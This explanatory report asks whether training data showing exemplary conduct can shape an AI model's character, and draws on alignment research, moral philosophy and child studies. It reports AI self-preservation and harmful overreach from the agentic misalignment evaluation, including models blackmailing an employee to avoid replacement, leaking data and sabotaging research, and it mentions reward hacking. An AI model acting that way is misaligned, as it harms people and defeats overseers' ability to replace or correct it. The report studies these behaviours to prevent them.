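# Can stories of exemplary behaviour in training data shape an AI model's character?

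## What the question means and how a model acquires a character

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, learn to write by predicting enormous amounts of human text. That text is full of characters, some admirable and some not. Some developers now produce stories and reports in which an AI system behaves well, and train their model on them in the hope that it will behave the same way.

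An exemplar is a character whose conduct a text presents as worth admiring and imitating. An exemplary narrative is a story that shows an exemplar acting well, often with the reasons and feelings behind the act. Training on such narratives can easily change what a model writes, but it is harder to determine what kind of change this is. The model may acquire a disposition, meaning a stable tendency to act in a certain way across varied situations, including unfamiliar ones and ones where acting that way requires a sacrifice. Or it may acquire only a surface style, reproducing the wording and tone of the stories without the tendency to act as their exemplars do.

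Suppose a developer trains a model on several thousand stories in which an AI learns that a newer system will replace it, thinks it over and helps with the handover. Later, while running a company's email account, the model receives a message that its own replacement starts on Friday. It might brief its successor and sign off. It might instead write a graceful paragraph about change, in the style of the stories, and then delete the message that authorises the switch. Or it might behave well here and badly a week later, when another firm runs it under another name.

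Ordinary text gives a developer little help in making an AI assistant comfortable with being turned off. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) lists this among the traits that an assistant may need and that fiction rarely supplies. The fictional machines it mentions are the Terminator and HAL 9000.

### From text prediction to an Assistant

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model receives the opening of a document and assigns probabilities to possible next tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token more probable. After trillions of tokens, this process produces a base model, which can continue almost any text.

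Continuing a text well takes more than grammar. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, give the example of a story that a base model completed. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it too, and David writes her a lukewarm reference. To write that ending, the model needed some representation of what each of them wants and knows. The researchers call the characters a model can simulate in this way "personas".

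A base model has no fixed character. If its input is a transcript of a user talking to an "AI assistant", it writes the assistant's next line by predicting what such a character would say, much as it would for David. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment prior" for the mix of good and bad conduct that a base model draws on for a given persona. The paper tests the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis, the idea that training on accounts of badly behaved AI helps to produce badly behaved AI.

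Midtraining continues pretraining's next-token prediction on a smaller, selected body of text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) uses this objective to distinguish midtraining from post-training, which has different objectives. The boundary between midtraining and pretraining is less clear. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term "midtraining" has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training.

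Post-training turns the base model into a product. Developers usually begin by finetuning it on example conversations, so that it learns to write the assistant's side. Then they use reinforcement learning, or a related method, to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The character that users talk to is called the Assistant.

These stages differ greatly in size. The open model in *Olmo 3* (2025) was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and midtrained on 100 billion, with another 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text it can handle. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the model's post-training at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining figure. These counts exaggerate the imbalance, because post-training conversations bear directly on the Assistant and very few web pages do.

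How much stories seen before post-training can shape a model's character depends on what post-training does. According to the persona selection model, post-training mostly selects and refines a character that the base model could already write. Earlier stories would then change which characters are available and how probable each one is. If post-training built the Assistant from nothing, the stories should matter much less. Marks and colleagues point to evidence that models represent the Assistant with many of the same internal features they use for characters in ordinary text, though the researchers are unsure how complete their account is.

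### Synthetic document finetuning

Most of the experiments with exemplary narratives use some version of synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model to predict the text of machine-written articles, stories or reports instead of conversations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's procedure in detail. It was meant to teach a model the contents of Claude's constitution, the company's written account of how Claude should behave and why.

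1. The researchers give a language model the constitution and a description of the documents they want.
2. That model lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and splits them into several thousand subtypes. This keeps the collection varied.
3. It drafts several documents for each subtype.
4. A fresh copy of the model reviews each draft against the constitution and rewrites it. A scoring step then removes documents that still conflict with the constitution.
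5. The researchers train a base model to predict the surviving documents, as if they were ordinary pretraining text.
6. They finetune the result on a small set of general conversations, so that it can hold a chat, and test it.

The details vary between studies. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) generated about 56,000 documents, some 200 million tokens, and mixed them in equal parts with standard pretraining text. It started from a model that had already been through post-training.

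Training a model on descriptions of a behaviour can make it perform that behaviour. The simplest evidence comes from a 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues, which Marks and colleagues recount. The training text contained many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but no examples of Pangolin doing so. When the researchers then told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German. *Social Priors* (2026) sorts later uses of the method by what the documents are about: facts about the world, the model's own situation, or how AI systems behave. Stories of admirable AI belong in the last group.

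Kutasov and colleagues also converted each set of documents into chats in which a user asks about the Assistant's values and the Assistant answers. They found that the documents taught the constitution's contents better than the chats did. They guess that a model is used to learning facts from documents, whereas a chat full of unfamiliar claims may teach it that the Assistant makes things up, but they say they do not fully understand the result.

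The method has also failed. *Shallow Beliefs* used documents that presented reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, as compatible with good conduct. The documents were meant to stop a model that later learned to reward hack from generalising to wider misbehaviour, but the paper reports that they did not.

### What a text can offer, and what a developer can do with it

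"Training on good examples" covers several different things. For an AI facing replacement, a text could offer any of the following:

- a demonstration in the Assistant's own voice, such as a chat in which a user announces the replacement and the Assistant helps to prepare it;
- a narrative about someone else, in which another AI, or a person, faces the same news;
- a description of traits, for instance an article reporting that this model takes replacement calmly;
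- a statement of principles, which argues for accepting such decisions, as a constitution might.

A demonstration comes closest to the behaviour the developer wants, but the same reply can come from many motives. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Model Spec Midtraining* that finetuning on demonstrations can fail in new settings because the examples do not settle which principle the model should carry over. A narrative can supply the motive by describing a character's reasoning and inner state along with the act, which is why Kutasov and colleagues added fiction to their documents.

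A narrative is about somebody else, and nothing in it ties the Assistant to the character. Even so, behaviour does transfer from the character to the Assistant, at least when it is bad. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers finetuned models on stories about helpful humans who begin to give subtly harmful advice after an insult. The Assistant then did the same to rude users in ordinary chats. Descriptions make the link to the Assistant explicit, as in the Pangolin case, but may contain no worked examples. Principles give reasons for behaviour, but a model may learn to recite them without acting on them, a risk that Kutasov and colleagues raise about their own method.

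Experiments seldom separate these kinds. The synthetic documents that Tice and colleagues generated include science fiction passages, research papers, news articles and textbook chapters, and they also give the AI's reasons for avoiding the alternative. A good result from this mixture is not yet evidence that stories in particular have an effect.

Besides adding text, a developer can remove, label or rewrite it to change what a model learns from. To identify text for removal, Tice and colleagues built a filter for discussion of AI and for hostile non-human intelligences such as HAL 9000, and it flagged 9.3% of their pretraining data. Labelling, known as conditional pretraining, keeps the text but marks each passage as good or bad so that the developer can later ask the model for the good kind. Rewriting keeps the subject but changes how it is treated. For example, a story about a machine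 resisting shutdown might be reframed to make clear what went wrong. Adding text leaves the bad material in place and supplies better examples alongside it. This is called upsampling when it raises the share of one kind of text. In their main experiment, Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents amounting to about 1% of the training tokens.

The choice of training stories affects a model's knowledge as well as its behaviour. A model trained without stories about machines resisting shutdown may not learn why resisting would be wrong. Tice and colleagues raise this concern about filtering and suggest that the best approach may combine adding examples, reframing existing accounts of misbehaviour, and removing material selectively.

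### Telling a disposition from a surface style

A similar problem arises with facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false claims in models, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, and asked whether the models believed them or merely repeated them. They tested whether a claim affected reasoning on related matters, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, whether the model maintained it when challenged, and whether the model's internal activations resembled those for real knowledge. Training on synthetic documents often produced beliefs that passed these tests, but claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained brittle.

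Character needs the same sort of tests, with conduct as the main evidence. Aristotle held that a virtuous person must also choose the act knowingly and for its own sake, but motives are much harder to establish in a model than behaviour. This report relies mainly on five tests.

One test of whether training has shaped a model's character is whether the behaviour appears in situations unlike those in the training. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that closely resembled one of its own tests for blackmail, and the blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But according to Kutasov and colleagues, in situations far from that training the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model without that training. The low blackmail rate was partly a result of the test's similarity to the training scenarios.

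One test of a character trait is whether it holds under pressure. A model can easily agree in an ordinary chat that an AI should accept replacement. The test is harder when replacement would defeat a goal the model has been given, or when an opponent argues back. When Slocum and colleagues had models debate an adversary, the models' support for claims given in a prompt weakened considerably, while their support for claims learned from synthetic documents mostly held.

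The evidence conflicts on whether traits acquired this way survive later training. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that models with a head start from constitutional documents kept it through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of midtraining on accounts of misbehaving AI tended to disappear after training on reasoning tasks. But Anthropic's reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, while OpenAI's consisted of mathematics, coding and similar problems, with no safety training. A trait may last when later training reinforces it and fade when later training is unrelated to it.

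A model's description of its own character may not match its conduct, so questionnaires, though easy to run, can mislead. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), researchers assigned models an agreeable or a self-controlled persona. The models' self-descriptions changed to match, but their behaviour on tests of flattery and risk-taking did not consistently follow. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared 25 models' self-reports with their choices in scenarios built from the same statements, and the self-reports predicted the choices poorly.

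A model's self-description can still help predict its behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that when detailed questions were put in the same session as the task, a model's answers predicted its behaviour about as well as people's stated intentions predict theirs. When the questions and task were in separate sessions, the answers no longer predicted sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but they predicted honesty about confidence almost as well as before. So we can tell which traits a model's self-description predicts only by checking it against the model's behaviour.

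A model's good conduct can depend on the name it is given. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a scenario with an opportunity to sabotage cancer research, and varied only the name of the AI in it. The model behaved much better as "Claude" than under randomly chosen names. They also found that models trained on the constitution answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. This dependence on a name is a serious weakness, because businesses often deploy the same model under names of their own.

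A model can pass some of these tests and fail others, so "disposition" is a matter of degree. Most experiments apply only two or three of the tests.

### The agentic misalignment evaluation

This research repeatedly uses a set of scenarios called the agentic misalignment evaluation, which Lynch and colleagues published in 2025 to test whether a model acting as an agent would do harm to protect itself or its goal. In the version that Li and colleagues describe, the model works as a company's email agent, learns from the messages that it may be replaced, and could prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking company data or endangering an employee. In the best-known scenario, the emails also reveal that an employee involved in the shutdown is having an affair, which the model could use to blackmail him. The score is the share of runs in which the model acts harmfully.

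Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, while Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards never do. The evaluation is now mainly of historical interest for the newest Claude models, but it remains useful for comparing training methods on older or smaller ones. Much safety training consists of short conversations, whereas here the model has to use tools over a long context, and nobody points out the opportunity for harm. To behave well, the model must also let its own replacement go ahead. The scenario therefore tests what a model does in a situation unlike that training when it has something to lose, and researchers can run it again after further training or under a different name.

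The scenario is well known, so a model may have read about it and recognise it. For this reason, Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models pretrained before it was published. A model that scores zero also cannot show further improvement, and Anthropic concedes that its audits cannot rule out harmful autonomous action in other circumstances.

Kutasov and colleagues attribute the early failures to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats and gave little guidance for an agent with tools and a secret in its inbox. On their account, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in such stories.

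## What philosophers say exemplars and stories can teach

Most philosophers who have written about learning from good examples agree that copying the act is not enough. They disagree about what else the learner has to take from an example, and about whether a story can supply it.

### Aristotle on copying a virtuous act

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle holds that intellectual virtues come mainly from teaching and moral virtues from habit. Nobody can train a stone to move upwards by throwing it into the air ten thousand times, because its nature is to fall. Human nature allows people to become virtuous, but they have to practise. They become just by doing just acts and brave by doing brave ones, much as they learn the lyre by playing it. Practice also produces bad lyre-players, so the habits a person forms in youth matter a great deal.

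This account looks circular. Someone who does just acts would seem to be just already, so how can doing them be the way to become just? Aristotle replies with a comparison. A person can produce a grammatical sentence by chance, or because somebody else suggested it. Only a person who produces it from their own knowledge of grammar is a grammarian. Virtue requires more than this. We can judge a craftsman's product without asking about his state of mind, but a person acts justly only if three conditions hold:

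1. The agent knows what he is doing.
2. He chooses the act, and chooses it for its own sake.
3. He acts from a firm and unchangeable character.

Suppose a new cashier watches an admired colleague refund a customer whom the shop has overcharged. The next day the cashier refunds another customer in the same way, and the shop happens to have overcharged that customer too. The customer gets the right money, but the cashier did not know that the shop owed it, wanted only to look like the colleague, and would have stopped if the manager had frowned. The cashier has copied the act perfectly but meets none of the three conditions.

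Aristotle still sees value in such copying. He thinks the second and third conditions come about through doing just and temperate acts often, so a beginner has to start without them. He takes a person's feelings about acting this way as the sign that they have acquired the virtue. Someone who abstains from a pleasure is temperate if they are glad to do so but not if they resent it, although an observer might see no difference in what they do.

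Aristotle criticises people who discuss virtue but never practise it, comparing them to patients who listen carefully to the doctor and follow none of the instructions. Readers of morally improving stories could easily make the same mistake, since a story shows someone else acting and doesn't require the reader to act.

### Zagzebski's exemplarism

A beginner also has to find the right people to copy. The American philosopher Linda Zagzebski has built a moral theory, exemplarism, on how we do this. In *Exemplarist Virtue Theory*, Zagzebski (2010) compares moral theories by what they treat as basic. Utilitarians, for instance, start from good states of affairs and define a right act as one that promotes them. Her theory starts from particular people.

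We find exemplars through admiration. Zagzebski (2013), in *Moral exemplars in theory and practice*, describes admiration as an attraction that comes with an urge to imitate. The urge can be indirect. She admires Robert Falcon Scott for his expedition to the South Pole, and though she has no wish to go there, she would like to be the kind of person who could.

The second step comes from the philosophy of language. People talked successfully about water for thousands of years without knowing its chemical composition. Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke explained this in the 1970s by proposing that "water" means, roughly, "whatever is the same liquid as that", said while pointing to some water. Zagzebski treats "good person" the same way. Good people are people like that, and we can point to Confucius or St Francis without knowing what makes them good. She then defines other moral terms by reference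 to such people. A virtue is a trait we admire in them, and a good outcome is one they aim at. A right act is the one such a person would think the balance of reasons favours.

Stories enter at the third step, where we have to find out what exemplars are like by observing them closely, as chemists eventually found out what water is. Zagzebski counts narratives as detailed observations of persons, alongside work in psychology and neuroscience. She leaves open whether exemplars share one psychological structure or have several, and "good person" might even turn out to be more like "tasty drink" than like "water".

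The last step is emulation, which has to pass on more than behaviour. In her 2017 book *Exemplarist Moral Theory*, Zagzebski defines a virtue as a deep and lasting acquired trait that we admire on reflection. Birondo (2017) notes in a review of the book that the trait includes both a disposition to feel a certain emotion, which starts and directs action towards an end, and reliable success in reaching that end. The cashier has no such emotion. According to Stueber (2023), in *Our Admiration for Exemplars and the Impartial Spectator Perspective*, Zagzebski answers that an admirer acquires the exemplar's motives and reasons by taking up the exemplar's perspective and simulating it.

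Zagzebski's whole account of moral learning depends on that last step, and in the 2013 article she does not settle how it works. She mentions the philosopher David Velleman's proposal that admirers wishfully picture themselves in the image of the person they admire, but she does not commit to it.

She is clearer that learners should first try to acquire an exemplar's traits, and then use the exemplar's acts as a model. An act that is right for the exemplar may be wrong for a learner with more weaknesses. Some situations also have no exemplary precedent. Someone who has made two conflicting promises and lied to escape one of them cannot ask what a saint would do, because a saint would not have got into that position. A beginner may do better to imitate someone only somewhat better, so that they can see how to become like that person.

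### Kant's objection

Immanuel Kant rejected the starting point of such a theory in 1785, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*. He argues that we cannot derive morality from examples, because we must first judge each example by moral principles to see whether it deserves to be a model. He says we must compare even Jesus with our ideal of moral perfection before we can recognise him as good. He does allow that examples can encourage us, by showing that people are able to do what morality demands.

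Exemplarists can reply that we recognise good people before we have the concepts to describe them. Stueber reads Zagzebski as holding that admiration makes this possible. When we admire someone, we see them as admirable, but we can be wrong. We may learn that they acted from selfish motives, or that people we trust do not share our admiration. If our admiration survives such reflection, we can rely on it. Zagzebski adds that we could be wrong about some exemplars but not about most, just as most of what we call water has to be water.

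Stueber doubts that reflection can do this much. People admire wealth, fame and physical prowess as well as courage and generosity. We could appeal to an idea of moral perfection to separate moral admiration from the rest, but then Kant's objection stands. Asking trusted people does not solve the problem, because we tend to trust our own group. A Nazi would not be swayed by the fact that most of the world regards Hitler as a monster. Stueber also cites research finding that children know from about the age of three that hitting is wrong even if a teacher allows it, but understand only later that some good acts go beyond duty. He thinks moral admiration depends on that later understanding.

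A case from Zagzebski's book supports Kant. One of the book's three main exemplars, the saint, is Jean Vanier, who founded the L'Arche communities for people with and without intellectual disabilities. In 2020 an inquiry that L'Arche had commissioned found credible testimony from six women that he had drawn them into manipulative sexual relationships. Zagzebski's theory allows us to withdraw our admiration, but the people who withdrew it did not need another exemplar to see that his conduct was wrong.

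So Kant seems to be right about what justifies calling someone a good example, but it does not follow that a learner must have the principle first. A child can learn a good deal from an admired aunt before being able to state any principle, and Aristotle thought that someone brought up well could start from the fact that something is right and learn the reason later.

Kant himself recommends teaching with exemplary stories. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he suggests telling a ten-year-old boy about an honest man whom powerful people press to join in slandering an innocent person, such as Anne Boleyn. They offer him gifts and high rank. When he refuses, his friends threaten to desert him, his relatives to disinherit him, and finally his prince to take his freedom and his life. These threats remove every advantage that might have explained his refusal. Kant expects the boy to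 move from approval to admiration, and then to a lively wish to be such a man. He also warns teachers against stories of "noble" deeds beyond the call of duty, which appeal to feeling more than to duty.

### Whether to copy the person or the ideal

Zagzebski's hero Leopold Socha raises a practical difficulty for teachers, because a pupil who sets out to be like him should not copy all of his motives and attitudes. Socha was a sewer inspector and former thief who risked his life to hide Jews from the Nazis for months in the sewers of a Polish city. Birondo recounts that he began only because they paid him, and that he apparently hoped the work would redeem his past sins. When the survivors came out, he reportedly told bystanders, "These are my Jews."

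One solution is to direct the pupil towards the qualities the person represents. Kristján Kristjánsson, a philosopher of education, has argued for this for two decades. In *Emulation and the use of role models in moral education* (2006), he argues that character educators who rely on role models have left three problems unsolved: why the method is needed, how to inspire students to emulate anyone, and what exactly to teach. He draws on Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, which describes emulation as distress at lacking good things that others like us have, together with an effort to deserve them. Someone who emulates in this sense wants the admired quality and need not copy the other person's habits.

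More recently, Kristjánsson argues in *Emotions Targeting Moral Exemplarity* that admiration and emulation explain much, but not all, of what people learn from exemplars. People can also feel drawn to moral ideals that go beyond any particular person. He explains this attraction as elevation, a term from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt that he interprets as a kind of moral awe.

In *Educating through exemplars*, Croce and Vaccarezza still focus on the person but call for more than one kind of exemplar, including moral saints, who are good in every respect, and moral heroes, who have a single outstanding virtue. They present two Italians as examples, Giorgio Perlasca as a hero and Gino Bartali as a saint. They compare heroes and saints on admirability, virtuousness, transparency and imitability, and conclude that a hero is easier to imitate. Socha might therefore teach courage better than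 a flawless person could, provided somebody tells the pupil which of his traits to copy.

That proviso raises Kant's point again, because a pupil who copies an ideal must be able to separate it from the person who embodies it, which already takes some moral judgment. Pupils can start copying the whole person without such judgment, but they may take on the person's faults too. Grigoletto (2018) draws a related distinction between following an exemplar by inference and strictly emulating one, and sees problems in asking ordinary people to emulate heroes and saints.

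People who copy others' behaviour may also come to share the motives behind it, even if they did not intend to. *Blurring the Lines between Imitation and Emulation in Moral Development* examines two autobiographical novels by Édouard Louis, whose main character, Eddy, deliberately copies friends and teachers for his own purposes, without sharing their motives. The article calls this "deliberate imitation" and suggests that it may be a transitional phase, which fits Aristotle's view that the motive can come after the practice. But the motive may never come, and a person might go on imitating for life.

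### What a novel can add

Philosophers who defend the moral value of literature think that a five-hundred-page biography of Socha can teach something that no summary of it contains.

Martha Nussbaum makes this case in *Love's Knowledge* (1990), in part through a scene from Henry James's novel *The Golden Bowl*. Maggie Verver and her widowed father Adam are so close that they are damaging both their marriages. Adam realizes they must part and offers to go to America with his wife. For Nussbaum, a summary such as "a father gives up his daughter for her good" leaves out most of what is right in his conduct. Adam manages to see Maggie as a grown woman with desires of her own, and he makes the offer in a way that spares her guilt, where the same words said coldly might do harm.

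Nussbaum concludes that attention to particulars is part of acting well, and that novels of this kind require the same attention from readers. She still gives general rules a role, since Adam and Maggie are both guided by standing commitments to the people around them, but Adam cannot work out from a rule how to speak to Maggie that afternoon.

In *The Company We Keep* (1988), the critic Wayne Booth compares books to friends. A reader spends hours with a book's characters and with its "implied author", the version of the writer that the text conveys. By hoping and fearing in response to the book, the reader practises a pattern of desire. Booth is cautious about later effects, and would rather ask what sort of company a book offers during the reading than whether it will make the reader virtuous afterwards. He recommends judging that company as we judge people, by comparing it with others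 we have known and discussing it with other readers.

Alasdair MacIntyre argues in *After Virtue* (1981) that we can understand an action only by placing it in the story of a person's life. A man digging his garden may be taking exercise, pleasing his wife or preparing for winter. To know which, we need to know something about his history and his marriage. Likewise, we can recognise a virtue only across a life, because a person who has it should show it in very different kinds of situation. MacIntyre's example is Hector in the *Iliad*, who shows the same courage when he parts from his wife and when he faces Achilles. He adds that children learn from stories what roles people can play and how lives in those roles tend to go.

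On MacIntyre's account, a collection of short stories about separate good acts would show that an honest character told the truth on a single occasion, but would leave out how the character's honesty stayed consistent over years.

### Doubts about learning from fiction

Richard Posner, a US federal judge who also wrote about literature, attacks Nussbaum and Booth in "Against Ethical Criticism" (1997). He points out that Germany was among the most cultured nations when it turned to Nazism, and that professors of literature do not seem to behave better than other people. He considers entering another mind morally neutral, because a reader can enter Macbeth's mind and a torturer can use an understanding of how others feel. He also accuses Nussbaum of choosing novels that suit values she already holds.

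That last charge is Kant's objection applied to the choice of books. Nussbaum replied that she had made her claims only about certain works. This fairly answers Posner's point about literature in general, but she thereby concedes that somebody has to choose the works by some standard.

Gregory Currie's *Imagining and Knowing* (2020) is the more careful of the two critiques. Currie grants that people may learn from fiction, but thinks defenders of this view have claimed far more than they can support. Readers often feel that a novel has taught them something about people, but that feeling is poor evidence that it has. Novelists have no proven expertise in psychology, and a plot can work well even if it misrepresents people. Currie wants evidence to settle the question, and psychologists have since run many experiments on readers and on children.

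Neither critic shows that stories leave their readers unchanged. Currie worries partly that readers pick up false ideas from fiction as easily as true ones. If so, stories can shape a learner, and whether they improve the learner depends on who selects the stories.

### Predictions for any learner

All of these writers had human beings in mind, but their disagreements lead to different predictions about anything that learns from examples.

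They differ, for instance, over whether a story must show motives. If Aristotle and Zagzebski are right, a learner who sees only the act should do well in similar cases and badly in others. The cashier can learn to refund the next customer by watching the colleague, but would need to learn the colleague's reason to speak up when a supplier has charged the shop too little. Nussbaum would want the story to show how the colleague noticed the problem as well. Kant would add that honesty should require a sacrifice in the story, because a refund that required little could have come from many motives. Kutasov and colleagues acted on a similar assumption when they wrote their characters' reasoning into their fiction for Claude.

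On Kant's view, a learner who has only examples cannot decide which to follow when two admired people act differently, or which rule to follow when one person's conduct fits two. Li and colleagues raise much the same worry about training models on demonstrations. Aristotle would expect examples and practice to work first and reasons to help later. An experimenter could test this by giving two groups of learners the same examples and principles in opposite orders, then comparing them on cases where the examples conflict.

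A developer who screens stories against a written constitution has already judged them by principles, as Kant requires, but the learner may not hold those principles itself. A learner that only reproduces approved examples is still imitating, and Kant gives imitation no place in morality.

Zagzebski considers admiration indispensable because it leads learners both to recognise exemplars and to imitate them. Even sympathetic critics think she relies on it too heavily. *Recognizing and Emulating Exemplars* accepts that people typically admire the exemplars they recognise, but denies that admiration is sufficient for recognising or emulating them. *Beyond admiration rethinking the nature of emulation qua role modelling* holds that emulation must include putting the role model's ideals into practice, so admiring someone without acting on those ideals does not count.

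Aristotle, Zagzebski, Nussbaum and Booth all assume that the learner has feelings. For Aristotle, the virtuous person takes pleasure in the right things, and for Nussbaum, emotion is part of seeing a situation correctly. Kant's learner needs reason to identify the right act, though Kant expects the ten-year-old to feel admiration and thinks human beings feel respect for the moral law. MacIntyre requires no particular feeling, but he does require someone with a continuous life who can answer for what they did earlier. A model that holds thousands of separate conversations at once has no such life in any obvious sense. Posner's and Currie's doubts apply whether or not the learner has feelings.

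If a language model has no feelings, it cannot have a virtue as Zagzebski defines one. It could still acquire a stable tendency to act well, because training can replace admiration in both of the roles she gives it, picking out exemplars and motivating imitation. The developer chooses the exemplars, and optimisation pushes the model towards the text whether or not the model admires anyone in it. The lack of feelings should matter after training, when the model meets a persuasive character whom no developer has vetted. Admiration or contempt might guide a person in deciding whether to follow that character. A model without these feelings would need some other basis for the decision, perhaps a principle.

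## Experiments on moral stories and role models in people

Most of the experiments relevant to Currie's doubts about fiction test people minutes after they hear or read a story. We therefore know much more about a story's immediate influence than about its role in forming character.

### Owning up after a story

*Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* (Lee, Talwar and colleagues, 2014) tested three stories that parents and teachers use to discourage lying, with 268 Canadian children aged three to seven. Each child sat facing away from a table and guessed the toys on it from their sounds. The last toy played a tune that gave no clue to what it was. The experimenter told the child not to look and left the room for a minute. A hidden camera showed that 198 of the 268 children peeked. The experimenter came back, covered the toy, read the child a story and asked whether they had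 looked.

In "Pinocchio", the hero's nose grows whenever he lies. In "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", a wolf eats a shepherd boy whom nobody believes any more. In "George Washington and the Cherry Tree", young George admits cutting down his father's tree, and his father praises him for telling the truth. A control group heard "The Tortoise and the Hare", which has nothing to do with lying. Only the Washington story made a detectable difference. It roughly tripled the odds that a child who had peeked would confess, compared with the control group (odds ratio 3.13, 95% confidence interval 1.42 to 6.92).

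The researchers then read 60 more children a version with a different ending, in which George denies cutting down the tree and his father finds out, takes away his axe and tells him he is disappointed. These children did not confess significantly more often than the control group. Lee and colleagues conclude that the original story works because it shows honesty leading to something good.

The experimenter's instructions could also explain the result. Before asking about the toy, she told children who had heard the original Washington story that she wanted them to be like George. She told the other two groups not to be like Pinocchio or the shepherd boy, so only the Washington group had someone to copy. The researchers report changing only the story in the second experiment, so she would have been asking children to be like a George who had just lied.

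Ding, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *An assessment of when moral stories promote children's honesty*, studied the effect of encouraging children to be like a story's hero, with 383 children aged three to six. According to Sai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children*, the positive story helped only when the experimenter gave this encouragement. Sai and colleagues' own experiment suggests that the encouragement may help but isn't always necessary. They gave none to 108 Chinese five- and six-year-olds, all of whom had peeked. After a story about a boy whose uncle praises him for confessing, 13 of 36 children confessed, compared with 3 of 36 after a neutral story and 5 of 36 after a story about punishment.

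In *The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour*, Liang, Wang and Zhou (2025) repeated both of the Canadian experiments with Chinese children aged 7 to 11. They counted 79% of the children as honest after the original Washington story and 43% after the neutral one. Their count includes children who never peeked and truthfully said so, which makes these figures hard to compare with the others. After the story with the changed ending, they counted 60% as honest, which was not significantly more than after the neutral story. The 11-year-olds showed no effect, but there were only 17 of them in that comparison and hardly any lied after either story.

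Other attempts failed, wholly or in part. Sai and colleagues describe a Romanian experiment in which neither kind of story increased confessions. NUS's *Tails of truth* (2025) reports that in Singapore, fables about animals affected the honesty of three- and four-year-olds but not of five- and six-year-olds. Sai and colleagues attribute the Singapore result to an unsuitable comparison group, in which many children confessed anyway.

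In all the peeking experiments described in detail here, the child heard the story after breaking the rule, so the experiments did not test whether it would have stopped children from cheating. The story could make them more willing to own up, but many still lied. Nearly two-thirds of the Chinese children denied peeking even after the story that worked best.

### Characters who resemble the learner

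Sai and colleagues point out that the unsuccessful experiments used an imaginary prince or an animal as the main character, and wonder whether only stories about real people make children more honest. Larsen, Lee and Ganea (2017) had already tested a similar idea for generosity. In their experiment, as described in the University of Toronto's *Choosing Dora over Franklin*, each child received ten stickers and could give some to another child. The experimenter then read the child either a book about sharing with human characters, the same book with animals in human roles, or a book about seeds, before measuring sharing again. According to Kidscreen's *Study* (2017), the 96 children were four to six years old, with 32 in each group.

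Children gave more after hearing the human story and less after the other two, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Human Characters, Not Animals, Teach Children Best Moral Lessons*. Among the children who heard the animal story, those who saw the animals as more like people shared more. The researchers suggest that the rest may not have seen the animals as similar to themselves.

Two later studies complicate this finding. *The animals in moral tales* tested 179 children aged three to seven with human and animal versions of two stories, one about sharing and one about being busy. All four groups gave more stickers afterwards, including those whose story never mentioned sharing, so a rise in giving after a sharing story is weak evidence that the child has learned its moral. *Hikaye Kitaplarından Öğrenme*, a thesis from Boğaziçi University in Istanbul, found that six-year-olds'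 sharing increased more after realistic stories than after animal or fantasy ones, but there was no such difference for helping or honesty.

In *Can Reading Personalized Storybooks to Children Increase Their Prosocial Behavior?*, Kruse, Faller and Read (2020) found that preschoolers shared no more after books in which a character had their own name than after other books. A matching name does not seem to be enough, and a child may need to see that the character's situation is like their own.

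Even a human role model's achievements can be remote from an older learner's own life. Han, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Attainable and Relevant Moral Exemplars Are More Effective than Extraordinary Exemplars*, asked five student volunteers in Korea to describe their work, then wrote two versions of each account with different numbers of hours volunteered. A student might tutor disadvantaged children for one hour a week in the attainable version and fifteen in the unattainable one. The researchers randomly assigned 59 undergraduates to read attainable stories, unattainable stories or ordinary news reports.

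Six weeks later, 54 of the students reported how much volunteering they had done in the past month, and the researchers checked that the organisations they named were genuine. Volunteering had increased more among readers of the attainable stories than among readers of the news, by a fairly large 0.73 standard deviations. Readers of the unattainable stories did not differ significantly from the news group. But both story groups had also written letters urging their friends to volunteer, which the news group had not, so the letters may explain part of the increase.

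The evidence from directly comparing attainable and unattainable stories is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The gap was 0.65 standard deviations, but with so few students it was not statistically significant in the main analysis. It was significant only in a second analysis, which looked at whether students had volunteered at all.

Han and colleagues then ran a study at a Seoul middle school, which 107 fourteen-year-olds completed. For eight weeks, two classes discussed the good deeds of people they knew, such as relatives, friends and teachers, and two classes discussed figures such as Mother Teresa and Martin Luther King. The two groups found their exemplars equally admirable and moving, but the students who discussed people they knew thought their exemplars were much easier to emulate. Twelve weeks after the first survey, these students had also increased their volunteering more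 than the other group, a small to medium effect, though the groups did not differ in their stated intention to volunteer.

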